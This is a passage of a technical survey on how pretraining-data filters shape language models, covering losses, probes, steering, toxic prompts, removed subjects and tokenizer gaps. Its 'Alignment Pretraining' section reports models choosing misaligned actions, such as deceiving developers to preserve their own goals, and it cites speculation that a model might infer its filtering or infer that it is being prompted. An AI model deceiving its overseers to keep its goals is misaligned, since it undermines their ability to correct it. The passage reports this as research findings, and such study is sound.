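Comparisons between other pairs of corpora are less useful because several things differ at once. On text from DCLM-baseline, the model trained on FineWeb has a perplexity of 53.1 and the one trained on DCLM-baseline has 32.3, a gap of 0.50 nats. But DCLM-baseline uses a different text extractor from FineWeb, one that often puts blank lines between sentences, so some of the gap comes from predicting line breaks.

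Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell C4 pages from FineWeb pages. It was right 87% of the time, and 72% after they removed the formatting. A simpler classifier that used only word counts reached 63%. Formatting, vocabulary and content therefore all help identify the pipeline that produced a page. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu share a text extractor, but a classifier could still tell their pages apart 78% of the time. Most of the differences between these two datasets come from the filter, which changes the mix of topics and page types. Comparing average losses doesn't separate these differences from selection on the target.

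### Stricter filters and larger models

If limited learning causes most of these gaps, the gaps should depend on how much the filter narrows the training text and on how capable the model is. Two recent studies varied these two factors separately.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) varied the filter's strictness. They trained classifiers to tell a high-quality reference set from a web corpus, then trained 350-million-parameter models on different top-scoring shares of the web corpus. The corpus was large enough that no model had to repeat text. For one reference set, KnowledgePile, they divided the documents into ten groups by classifier score and measured the models' loss on each group.

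As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring documents and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring ones. The average loss over the whole reference set fell and then rose. Models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web corpus, even though the filter used that set to define good text.

This happens because an ideal classifier of this kind ranks a document by how much more probable it is in the reference set than on the web. A reference document that reads like an ordinary web page gets a low score, so a strict filter removes the web pages that resemble it. Calling a whole dataset "high quality" and treating it as accepted text would therefore have hidden both effects.

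Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether training on cleaner text can make a model better at predicting dirtier text than training on the dirtier text itself. With perfect training it could not, because the best training data for predicting any kind of text is text of the same kind. Any advantage would have to come from clean text being easier to learn from. They found such an advantage when they made the dirty documents artificially, but not when they used a quality classifier to choose the subsets. In the classifier case, training on the cleaner text gave a higher loss on the rejected text, as expected.

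Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used benchmark tasks instead of loss in an earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and the Pile under several filters, then fine-tuned them on each task. Removing low-quality documents improved most results, even though it left less text, but results on tasks based on high-quality text did not necessarily improve. This fits the Wikipedia result above, although fine-tuning makes these results hard to compare with a difference in loss.

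Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) provide the evidence on model size in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes, and measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts. All of this test text is much cleaner than Common Crawl, though none of it is exactly what the five filters would accept.

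For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave a lower loss than the unfiltered sample however long the model trained. From 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than all five after enough training, and this happened sooner in larger models. Unlike in the equal-token design, the models trained on filtered text had less distinct text and repeated it more often. Even so, knowledge of the filter would give a small advantage that stays the same for every model size, so an advantage that shrinks with size and then reverses must come mainly from something else.

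Mohri and colleagues tested this further by adding junk to the sample, up to eight times its size. One kind was real web pages with their words shuffled. With the largest amount of junk, about one page in nine was intact. An ideal predictor would lose at most ln 9, or 2.2 nats, on an intact page, because it would recognize the type of page from the first few words. On a page of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.002 nats per token.

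The smallest model did visibly worse with any amount of shuffled text. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled text than without it, except at the largest amount. Shuffled pages still contain information about which words occur together, and a large enough model can learn from this without becoming worse at predicting normal text.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, at about 10^30 arithmetic operations of training, the full pool of 240 trillion tokens could start to give better results than the text kept by a standard set of filters. The figure is very uncertain because it is based on samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

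## Whether a model represents the filter's verdict internally

Losses show how well a model predicts, but not how it arrives at its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a language model might represent the procedure that produced its training text, which would include the filter. Testing this requires evidence from inside the model. It also requires separating four claims that are easy to confuse:

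1. The text the model generates reflects the filter.
2. A researcher can read the filter's score from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text.
3. The score is readable because the model trained on filtered text.
4. The model uses the score to predict the next token.

None of these claims implies the next. A program that only counts which token follows which can generate text that reflects the filter, even though it has no activations. A model trained on unfiltered text probably encodes how educational a page is, because this helps it predict any page. A model can also encode information that doesn't affect its predictions.

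### What training rewards

Representing the filter's verdict would not help a model trained on accepted text predict tokens, because the verdict is the same for every page in the corpus. The acceptance probability h, however, varies as a document unfolds, and it appears in the formula for the filtered next-token probabilities.

But the formula uses only ratios of h. In the bee example, h is 0.8 after "First" and 0.2 after "Our", and "First" follows the opening sentence in 80% of the accepted pages and "Our" in 20%. If the developers also discard half of the accepted pages at random, h falls to 0.4 and 0.1, but the correct predictions stay at 80% and 20%. Therefore, no model could learn from the accepted text which of these two filters its developers had used.

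Training doesn't reward learning the ratio separately from the base probabilities either, because a model that learns only "80% First, 20% Our" already has the lowest possible loss.

A model can often use a simpler variable in place of h. In the ten-token example, where the filter allows at most one b, a model only has to track whether a b has appeared and how many tokens remain. These two facts determine h. A researcher could therefore calculate h very accurately from the model's activations, even if the model never calculates it.

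The same example shows how filtering could create an internal variable in a model. The base tokens are independent, so remembering an earlier b doesn't help predict unfiltered text. In the filtered text, remembering it accounts for about half of the possible gain. Quality filters are different, because knowing whether a page explains or advertises also helps predict unfiltered web text.

### Generated text and its source corpus

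The text that models generate carries recognizable marks of their training corpora. Mansour and Heckel first fine-tuned a transformer with 160 million parameters to identify which corpus a text came from. The classifier was right 74.8% of the time on C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which all come from Common Crawl and went through similar processing. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. People find such differences hard to detect. Two machine-learning researchers who studied examples from C4 and FineWeb before sorting 50 new texts from each averaged 63%, while the classifier reached 88% on the same two-way task.

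Mansour and Heckel then generated text with three existing models, each trained on one corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-baseline, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. They prompted each model with a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora traced 89.15% of the generated texts to the right corpus, close to its 89.76% accuracy on original text.

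A model's texts also reflect the proportions of its training mixture. Another model was trained on four of the seven sources in a corpus called SlimPajama. A seven-way classifier assigned almost none of this model's texts to research papers or the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which were both missing from the training mix. It labeled some as C4, which was also missing but is drawn from Common Crawl, which was in the mix.

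These tests support only the claim about output, because they use nothing but finished texts. Any generator that reproduces the filtered distribution will do as well on them as the original corpus, however it works internally. Many of the marks come from other parts of the pipeline. For example, a model trained on DCLM-baseline can copy its blank lines between sentences without any information about quality. When Mansour and Heckel had a language model rewrite pages from C4 and FineWeb, a classifier could still tell which dataset a page came from 79.5% of the time, but this fell to 66.0% when the instructions also discouraged formatting.

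Scoring generated text with the filter's own classifier is more direct. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter C4 and to score 20-token texts that their models generated without a prompt. For the model trained on all of C4, the chance that at least one of 25 texts scored above 0.5 was 16%. If the texts are independent, this implies that about 0.7% of single texts scored above 0.5, close to the 0.6% of C4 documents that did. For the model trained under the strictest filter, the chance was 4%, which implies about 0.16% of single texts under the same assumption.

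That filter removed every document scoring above 0.05, so an ideal predictor of the filtered corpus would never write a whole document that scored 0.5. But a 20-token fragment can score much higher than the document it belongs to, so the remaining 0.16% doesn't show how far the model is from ideal.

### Reading the verdict from activations

To find out what information activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations while the model stays fixed. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the information is present in a fairly simple form.

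For some filters, a probe is almost guaranteed to succeed. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is itself a linear probe, a linear regression on the embeddings of a model trained before FineWeb-Edu existed. A probe should recover a similar score from any language model with equally rich representations. The medical-token filter that Rathi and Radford built is also a linear probe, on small language models whose training text still included medicine. Recovering a filter's score from a model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of filtering. A difference between filtered and unfiltered models would be more informative.

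Rathi and Radford compared filtered and unfiltered models by training linear probes to separate medical tokens from others, using the same kind of labels they had used to build the filter. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models, and the gap closed as the models grew. The filtered models therefore represent something close to the filter's verdict on each token. But the unfiltered models represent it at least as clearly, so there is no sign that filtering produced this representation.

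The two kinds of model may still carry different information. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell tokens in neurology papers from tokens in infectious disease papers, and the probes did worse on the filtered models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model separates tokens it has been trained on from tokens it has not, which is easier than recognizing a subject. This would explain why it can tell medicine from everything else but has trouble telling medical fields apart.

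If they are right, the signal indicates unfamiliar text, and it agrees with the filter only because the filter made medical text unfamiliar. It would presumably also respond to a page in a language that the corpus lacked, even if the filter would have kept that page. Rathi and Radford did not test this.

### Probes for toxicity

Filtering out toxic text makes toxicity harder to read from a model's activations. Welbl and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their models' final-layer activations to recognize toxic comments. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the model trained under the strictest filter. The labels came from a public set of annotated comments rather than from Perspective API, although the API was also trained on annotated comments.

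The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of the drop may be unrelated to toxicity. Probing the smaller unfiltered model, which has roughly the same overall loss as the filtered one, would help separate the two explanations.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They trained models with about a billion parameters on the same amount of C4, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the text. They then trained a probe on each attention head, a unit through which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Each probe was trained to predict whether people had judged a text toxic.

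With 25% 4chan text, average probe accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher than with C4 alone (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More importantly, more heads became very good at the task, which the average doesn't show. The amount of C4 was constant, so a loss of clean text can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on a toy transformer that had to represent 12 patterns in only four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in training had directions in the activations that overlapped more with those of other patterns, and they became more distinct as the model trained on more examples. A filter that removes most toxic text may similarly leave toxicity mixed up with other properties.

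These results are evidence against the idea that filtering gives a model a detector for rejected text. They don't rule it out, because the probes tested for what people consider toxic and could have missed a signal for text unlike the training corpus. Rathi and Radford think toxicity and medicine differ because toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless contexts in a filtered model's training data, so these words don't stand out as untrained.

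### Changing the activations

A probe cannot show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Both toxicity studies did so, though their aim was to make models less toxic.

Welbl and colleagues pushed their models' activations toward lower predicted toxicity as the models generated text. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a nontoxic prompt was toxic fell from 44% to 25% in the unfiltered model, and from 17% to 9% in the strictly filtered one. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of the 30 attention heads where the probes worked best. The weakest shift lowered the average toxicity score of generated text from 41 to 36 (out of 100) in the model trained on C4 alone, and from 50 to 16 in the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Loss on ordinary web text rose by only 0.03 nats in both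 of these models.

A direction related to toxicity can influence what a model writes. But steering along this direction also works in models trained without the filter in question, and Li and colleagues found that it worked better after they added toxic text to the training data. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about whether filtered models represent their filter. It also doesn't show that a model relies on this direction when no one is steering it.

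### Hidden properties that do vary

Language models can learn to infer facts about a text that nobody tells them, if those facts help with prediction. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial texts. Each came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Predicting such a text involves estimating which grammar produced it and averaging the predictions of the possible grammars:

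P(next | prefix) = Σ P(next | prefix, grammar) × P(grammar | prefix).

A model trained without labels learned to do something like this. Linear probes could recover information about the grammar from its activations after only five tokens. Other models were trained on texts, half of which began with a label identifying the grammar. When tested without labels, the models whose labels had given three or all five of the choices scored around chance after five tokens and largely caught up after 50 to 100.

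The labels had made inferring the grammar less necessary, so the models learned to infer it less well. A filter's verdict is an extreme case because it never varies in the training text, so a model never needs to infer it. The loss would not have revealed the difference between these models, since without labels at test time their losses were within 0.0005 nats of each other at every position Higuchi and colleagues list.

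The closest study of a real filter's score is *Beyond URLs*, by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025). They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, some with labels such as the web address or educational score attached to each text. They then trained probes to predict the FineWeb-Edu classifier's rounded score for each page (3, 4 or 5). The probes used activations from at most the first 100 tokens, so on longer pages they had to predict a score that depended partly on text still to come, much as h does.

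The probes were least accurate on the model trained without labels. A model trained with the detailed score written after each text could predict that score very accurately. Models of this size can evidently work out the filter's score when training rewards doing so, and ordinary training on filtered text seems to leave the score less accessible. But every page in the test had passed the filter, which keeps pages that score 3 as well as those that score 5. Fan and colleagues also had no model trained on unfiltered FineWeb, so the comparison can't show what the filter contributed.

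They found some sensitivity to quality without labels, too. In one model, they put the same five meaningless tokens before most texts. The model's attention to these tokens differed between documents of low, medium and high quality, but not as clearly between topics or formats. This need not mean that the model ranks documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which studies labels such as web addresses, suggests that a model may learn to favor useful sources, or may only organize its representations by group without learning which groups are better.

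### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published study that probes for a corpus filter's exact score in matched models and then tests whether the filtered model uses it. The relevant work is scattered, so such a study may exist. The studies above each have some of the necessary parts:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Models with and without the filter | Activations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
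| Rathi and Radford | Labels used to build the filter | Yes | No |
| Welbl and colleagues | Toxicity of comments | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Toxicity as judged by people | No, toxic text added instead | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | The filter's score, on accepted pages | No | No |
| Higuchi and colleagues | The source grammar | No filter | No |

A researcher could compare two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, one from FineWeb and the other from FineWeb-Edu. Both would process held-out pages, including ones the filter rejected, and a linear probe on each model would use activations partway through a page to predict the FineWeb-Edu classifier's score for the whole page. A more accurate probe on the FineWeb-Edu model would suggest that filtering had made the score easier to read from the activations. The test pages should include unfamiliar kinds of text that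 the classifier rates highly, so that a probe can't predict the score accurately just by detecting unfamiliarity.

The next step would be to remove the probe's direction from the filtered model's activations and measure its next-token probabilities. If the model combines base probabilities with something like h, its predictions should move toward those of the unfiltered model. In the bee example, the probability of "First" should fall from 0.8 toward 0.5, and that of "Our" should rise from 0.2 toward 0.5. Removing a random direction from the filtered model, or the corresponding direction from the unfiltered model, should not have this effect.

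This is a stricter test than making text more or less educational, because the formula predicts how far each token's probability should move. The log-probability of "First" should fall by up to 0.47, and that of "Our" should rise by up to 0.92. A model could fail the test even if its output reflected the filter perfectly, because it might have learned the filtered probabilities directly, with no separate correction to remove.

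On real web text, the result could be hard to interpret because training on different mixes of pages would also make the two models differ. On FineWeb-Edu text, this effect seems to matter far more than knowledge of the filter. An artificial language like the one Higuchi and colleagues used would avoid much of the problem. A researcher could discard texts by a known rule, such as a limit on how often one symbol appears, and calculate both the base probabilities and h exactly at every prefix. If that symbol's count did little to help predict the unfiltered texts, training on them would do little to encourage a model to track it.

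The order of training may also matter. A model that trains only on filtered text never learns the base probabilities, so it has nothing to correct. But a model that trains on unfiltered text first has already learned those probabilities when it reaches the filtered text, and adjusting them by something like h might be the easiest change for it to learn. If any model represents its filter separately, the second kind seems more likely to.

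## Prompts that the filter would have rejected

Filters evaluate whole documents, but a user gives a model only the beginning of one. A prompt can therefore resemble text that the filter removes and still begin documents that pass. Under the C4 rule against curly brackets, a page that starts with "int main()" passes if no curly bracket follows, so the acceptance probability h is small but positive. If the prompt already contains a curly bracket, no continuation can make the page pass, so h is zero and the filtered distribution q doesn't define a next token.

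### Prompts with a small chance of passing

When h is positive, an exact predictor of accepted text continues the prompt in a way that makes the whole document acceptable. In the ten-token example, where the filter allows at most one b, h is 0.387 after "b" because 61% of the documents that start with b in the base distribution contain another b. The filter rejects those documents, so the exact predictor completes this prompt with nine a's.

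For a more realistic case, suppose 1,000 base pages open with the same insult. On 980 of them the abuse continues, and the other 20 are court reports that quote it. A toxicity filter keeps all 20 court reports and, by mistake, 20 of the abusive pages. It therefore keeps 40 of the 1,000 pages, so h is 0.04 after the insult. The share of pages that continue as court reports rises from 2% to 50%, a factor of 25, which is the largest increase possible for that h.

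A real model would have only 40 pages to learn this from, and mistakes on them would barely raise its average loss. If a prompt begins one accepted page in 100 million, an extra loss of 50 nats on each such page raises the average by only 0.0000005 nats per page. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prove a related result about learning a task from examples in the prompt. For certain artificial texts, an ideal predictor can learn this way, but another predictor can come arbitrarily close to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence and still fail on prompts with enough examples. A low average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model handles rare prompts as q would.

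### Prompts that begin no accepted document

In the ten-token example, a predictor might have to choose a token after any of 1,023 prefixes. Only 55 of them occur in accepted documents. The other 968 contain at least two b's, and the shortest is "b b".

Consider two learners trained on a very large number of accepted documents. The frequency learner stores how often each token followed each of the 55 prefixes. For any other prefix, it falls back on the overall share of b's in accepted text, 5.3%. The rule learner has learned how likely a b is at each position, and that a b never comes after an earlier b. Both give the correct probabilities on every accepted document, so both have the lowest possible loss, 1.904 nats per document. They differ after "b b":

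| Predictor | Probability that b comes next | Chance of at least one more b in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.100 | 57% |
| Frequency learner | 0.053 | 35% |
| Rule learner | 0 | 0% |

Other learners could give b any probability here without raising their loss on accepted text. For example, one might learn to allow a b whenever the number of earlier b's is even. This rule works perfectly on accepted documents, where that number is always 0 or 1, but it allows a third b after "b b".

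Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated the same thing with a real network. They trained a transformer on texts such as "aaabbb", in which the numbers of a's and b's are equal and no a comes after a b. This amounts to a hard filter that rejects any text breaking either rule. They then gave the network prompts such as "abaa", which break the order rule but can still be completed with equal numbers of a's and b's. The network balanced the numbers 43.7% of the time. Two more networks received extra training on helpful or misleading completions of such prompts. All three reached the same loss on ordinary test text, but their success rates on the rule-breaking prompts varied widely.

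The type of network may matter too. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained several types on the same kind of text:

| Network | Loss on ordinary test text | Follows both rules after ordinary prompts | Balances the numbers after impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 44% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% |
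| Mamba | 0.019 | 100% | 30% |

Choosing tokens at random would succeed about 15% of the time. The ranking is uncertain because each network was run only five times, and the standard deviation for three of the four was 16 to 25 percentage points. Success also depends heavily on the rule. When the texts had equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, each network balanced the numbers after at most 19% of impossible prompts, but the transformer paired square brackets correctly 98% of the time after a prompt that broke the rule for parentheses.

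Mészáros and colleagues suggest that an ideal learner would complete impossible prompts by following the simplest explanation of its training data. For "b b", this would favor the rule learner, since "no b after an earlier b" is much simpler than a table of 55 prefixes with a fallback. They found that their transformer learned the simpler rule about order before the rule about equal numbers, but this doesn't show whether real language models prefer simple explanations of a web filter.

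### Prompts as text that reached the training set

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes that, in general, a prompt conditions the model on those tokens existing in the world, and the model predicts what would follow if they had made it into the training set. Text must pass the filter to enter the training set. On this reading, a model given an insult would infer that it comes from the kind of page that passes, such as a court report. Exact inference from q does this when h is positive.

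When h is zero, a model that reasoned this way would need another explanation for the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model given a sufficiently unlikely text might conclude that someone is prompting it. It might then predict how that person would extend the prompt, instead of what would follow in a genuine document.

They also report informal tests with dates. A genuine article from 2030 can't be in a corpus collected in 2022, so a model that accounted for the date of collection should treat such an article as fake or fictional. They asked text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022, even when it accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. This fits their interpretation, but other answers don't. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100, and it accepted a report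 of snowy weather in New York in July. They consider the evidence weak.

The interpretation also matters for developers who filter a corpus to change what a model treats as plausible. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing text that contradicts a condition the model is meant to treat as true, such as that researchers have already solved a difficult problem. They warn that this works only if the model does "not just start predicting your filtering process". A model that did so might infer that the problem is still unsolved and that someone has removed the pages that mention this. It would need other clues to infer this, because the text that passes the filter doesn't reveal the filter by itself.

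The main objection is that training doesn't require a network to treat prompts this way. The training loss doesn't depend on the network's predictions after a prompt with h = 0, and barely depends on them where h is tiny. A network could continue an insult with more insults because text usually keeps the same tone, and this would hardly affect its loss on accepted pages. Which of these a network does is an empirical question.

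### Toxic prompts

Welbl and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They gave their models 100,000 prompts from English web text, generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. The table gives the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Training text | Toxic prompt | Nontoxic prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
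| All of C4 | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 4% |

The strictest filter reduces the chance of toxic output to about half its original value when the prompt is toxic, and to a quarter when there is no prompt. Filtering therefore seems to have less effect with prompts that the filter would probably have rejected.

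But part of this difference comes from measuring whether toxic text appears at least once in 25 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to be toxic, the chance of a single continuation being toxic would fall from 7.8% to 2.1% with toxic prompts and from 0.70% to 0.16% without a prompt, a factor of about four in both cases. These figures are rough because the assumption is questionable for toxic prompts, some of which probably provoke toxic text far more than others.

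The strictly filtered model is still more likely to write toxic text after a toxic prompt (41%) than the unfiltered model is without a prompt (16%). An exact predictor of the filtered corpus would probably be very unlikely to continue a toxic prompt with more toxicity, because a page with a toxic opening could pass the 0.05 threshold only if the rest of the page brought its score down. But by the rough single-continuation figures, toxic text is 13 times as likely after a toxic prompt as without a prompt in the filtered model, and 11 times as likely in the unfiltered one. Both models seem to continue in the tone of the prompt, and the filtered model shows no sign of compensating for a toxic opening.

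These results are harder to interpret because the continuations are short. Twenty tokens may be too few to judge toxicity, and a word cut off at the end can look like an insult. Welbl and colleagues found similar results with longer texts that ended in complete sentences.

The model trained on all of C4 had also trained on filtered text, because C4 was itself filtered with a word list. Many of the toxic prompts presumably contain a listed word, so no page in C4 could begin with them. GPT-2's training corpus had 4.3% toxic documents, compared with 0.6% in C4. Yet GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once for 88% of toxic prompts, and the C4 model did for 87%. Without a prompt, GPT-2's figure was twice as high, 33% compared with 16%. The models differ in other ways, and the figures for toxic prompts are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a difference. Even so, the word list doesn't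 seem to stop a model from continuing a toxic prompt with more toxic text.

### Questions about a removed subject

A filter that removes a subject also removes the knowledge needed to answer questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) to chat, then asked them common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers.

Token filtering made the answers much worse, but the paper's main text and chart caption give different figures. In the main text, the answers were four times less coherent and relevant and ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. In the caption, they were three times less coherent and relevant and up to 20 times less correct. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect. Neither method made much difference to answers on nonmedical questions.

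The models trained on filtered text used medical words when a question contained them, but almost always incorrectly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then repeated that word over and over. Another was fluent but false, listing cancer among the possible causes of dry lips.

If these models had treated a medical question as the start of a text that passes the filter, they should have steered away from medicine. Instead, they stayed on the subject, though they had learned little about it. This is weak evidence against the conditioning interpretation, because chat training may have taught them to stay on the subject of a question.

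Developers might prefer a model that refuses to answer such questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the chat models to refuse health questions but answer general ones, then measuring refusals on new questions of both kinds:

| Filtering method | New health questions | New general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refuses about twice as often as the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
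| Loss masking | Refuses slightly less often than the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Document filtering | Refuses only slightly more often than on general questions | Refuses many questions it should answer |

After token removal, medical words are mostly new to the model, and Rathi and Radford suggest that it learns to refuse based on their unfamiliarity. This may also explain the poor result for document filtering. The filter keeps nonmedical documents that contain some medical tokens, which would make the boundary between medical and other text less clear to the model. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation of the document-filtering result.

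Their results contrast with earlier work on toxicity, which found that models trained on less toxic text could be harder to teach to refuse toxic requests. Toxic text contains few unfamiliar tokens, whereas medical text contains many for a model trained with medical tokens removed.

### Text about artificial intelligence

In another experiment, filtering changed how models answered questions about the removed subject without making the answers look more random. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on an unfiltered corpus and on a version with most text about AI removed. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main training data, and they replaced the flagged documents with repeats of the remaining ones. The filtered corpus still contained some basic information about AI.

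They then described situations to the models, told them they were AI assistants, and asked them to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to preserve the model's own goals. The blocklist would probably have removed a page that began with one of these questions. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
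|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model with no relevant knowledge would choose the misaligned action about half the time, since the team presented the two actions in both orders. Filtering moved the results further from 50%, so the filtered model was evidently not just guessing. It may have relied on what it had learned about how people and organizations ought to behave. If so, it generalized from text the filter accepted, because the filtered distribution contains little or nothing about what an AI assistant would do.

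The added stories of well-behaved AI made up only about 1% of the training text, but they changed the answers more than filtering out most of the existing examples of AI behavior did. They also improved the answers to the textbook questions, for which the team had written no stories.

### Missing grammatical constructions

A filter can remove every example of a grammatical construction, so that its probability in the filtered text is zero. A model that learned this as a prohibition should treat the construction like a grammatical mistake. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tested this by removing constructions from a training corpus and evaluating the resulting models on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones. The models were small and trained on relatively little data, but they still mostly preferred the acceptable sentences. Transformers predicted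 ordinary text better than LSTMs, but both generalized equally well to the missing constructions.

These tests compare two sentences, so they can't show how much filtering lowered the probability of the acceptable one. They do show that models can learn from other constructions to prefer an acceptable construction missing from the training text to an unacceptable one. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) found the same for phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which models learned from related constructions without any genuine examples.

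*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing examples from the training text had no consistent effect across transformers and LSTMs. In one case, removing direct examples made LSTMs worse at the rules for contracting "want to" to "wanna". In others, removal seemed to help, possibly because the removed sentences were complex and the remaining text was easier to learn from.

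### Missing words and symbols

Filtering can also affect a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can process and produce. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the English part of the vocabulary of Google's T5 model came from the filtered C4 text, so words on the blocklist have no tokens of their own. T5 processes "sex" as "s" followed by "ex". A user can still include such a word in a prompt, but the model did not learn that combination of tokens from C4.

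Curly brackets are a more extreme case, because they can't be divided into smaller pieces. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) explains that T5's tokenizer replaces symbols missing from its own training text with an "unknown" token. If this happens to curly brackets, the model can't distinguish an opening bracket from a closing one or from any other unknown symbol, and it can't write either bracket. Two different prompts can then become identical before the model makes any prediction.

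This causes practical problems for people who use T5 to write code. *The Role of Output Vocabulary in T2T LMs for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2023) studied queries in SPARQL, a database language that uses curly brackets. The researchers knew from the original T5 paper that its training corpus lacked these brackets, so they replaced them with other text in advance, but they missed some other symbols, such as "^". These symbols accounted for roughly half of the 100 errors they examined. With one of the substitute vocabularies they tried, the model correctly answered 90 of the 100 questions behind those errors.

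If developers build the vocabulary before they filter the training text, it may contain a token that the filter almost completely removes from the corpus. A prompt can still include this token, but training will have barely adjusted the numbers that represent it, so its effect on the continuation may be largely arbitrary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents automatic methods for finding such under-trained tokens. Finding one doesn't show that a filter was responsible, because a token can also be rare in the training text for other reasons, such as the vocabulary having been built from different text.
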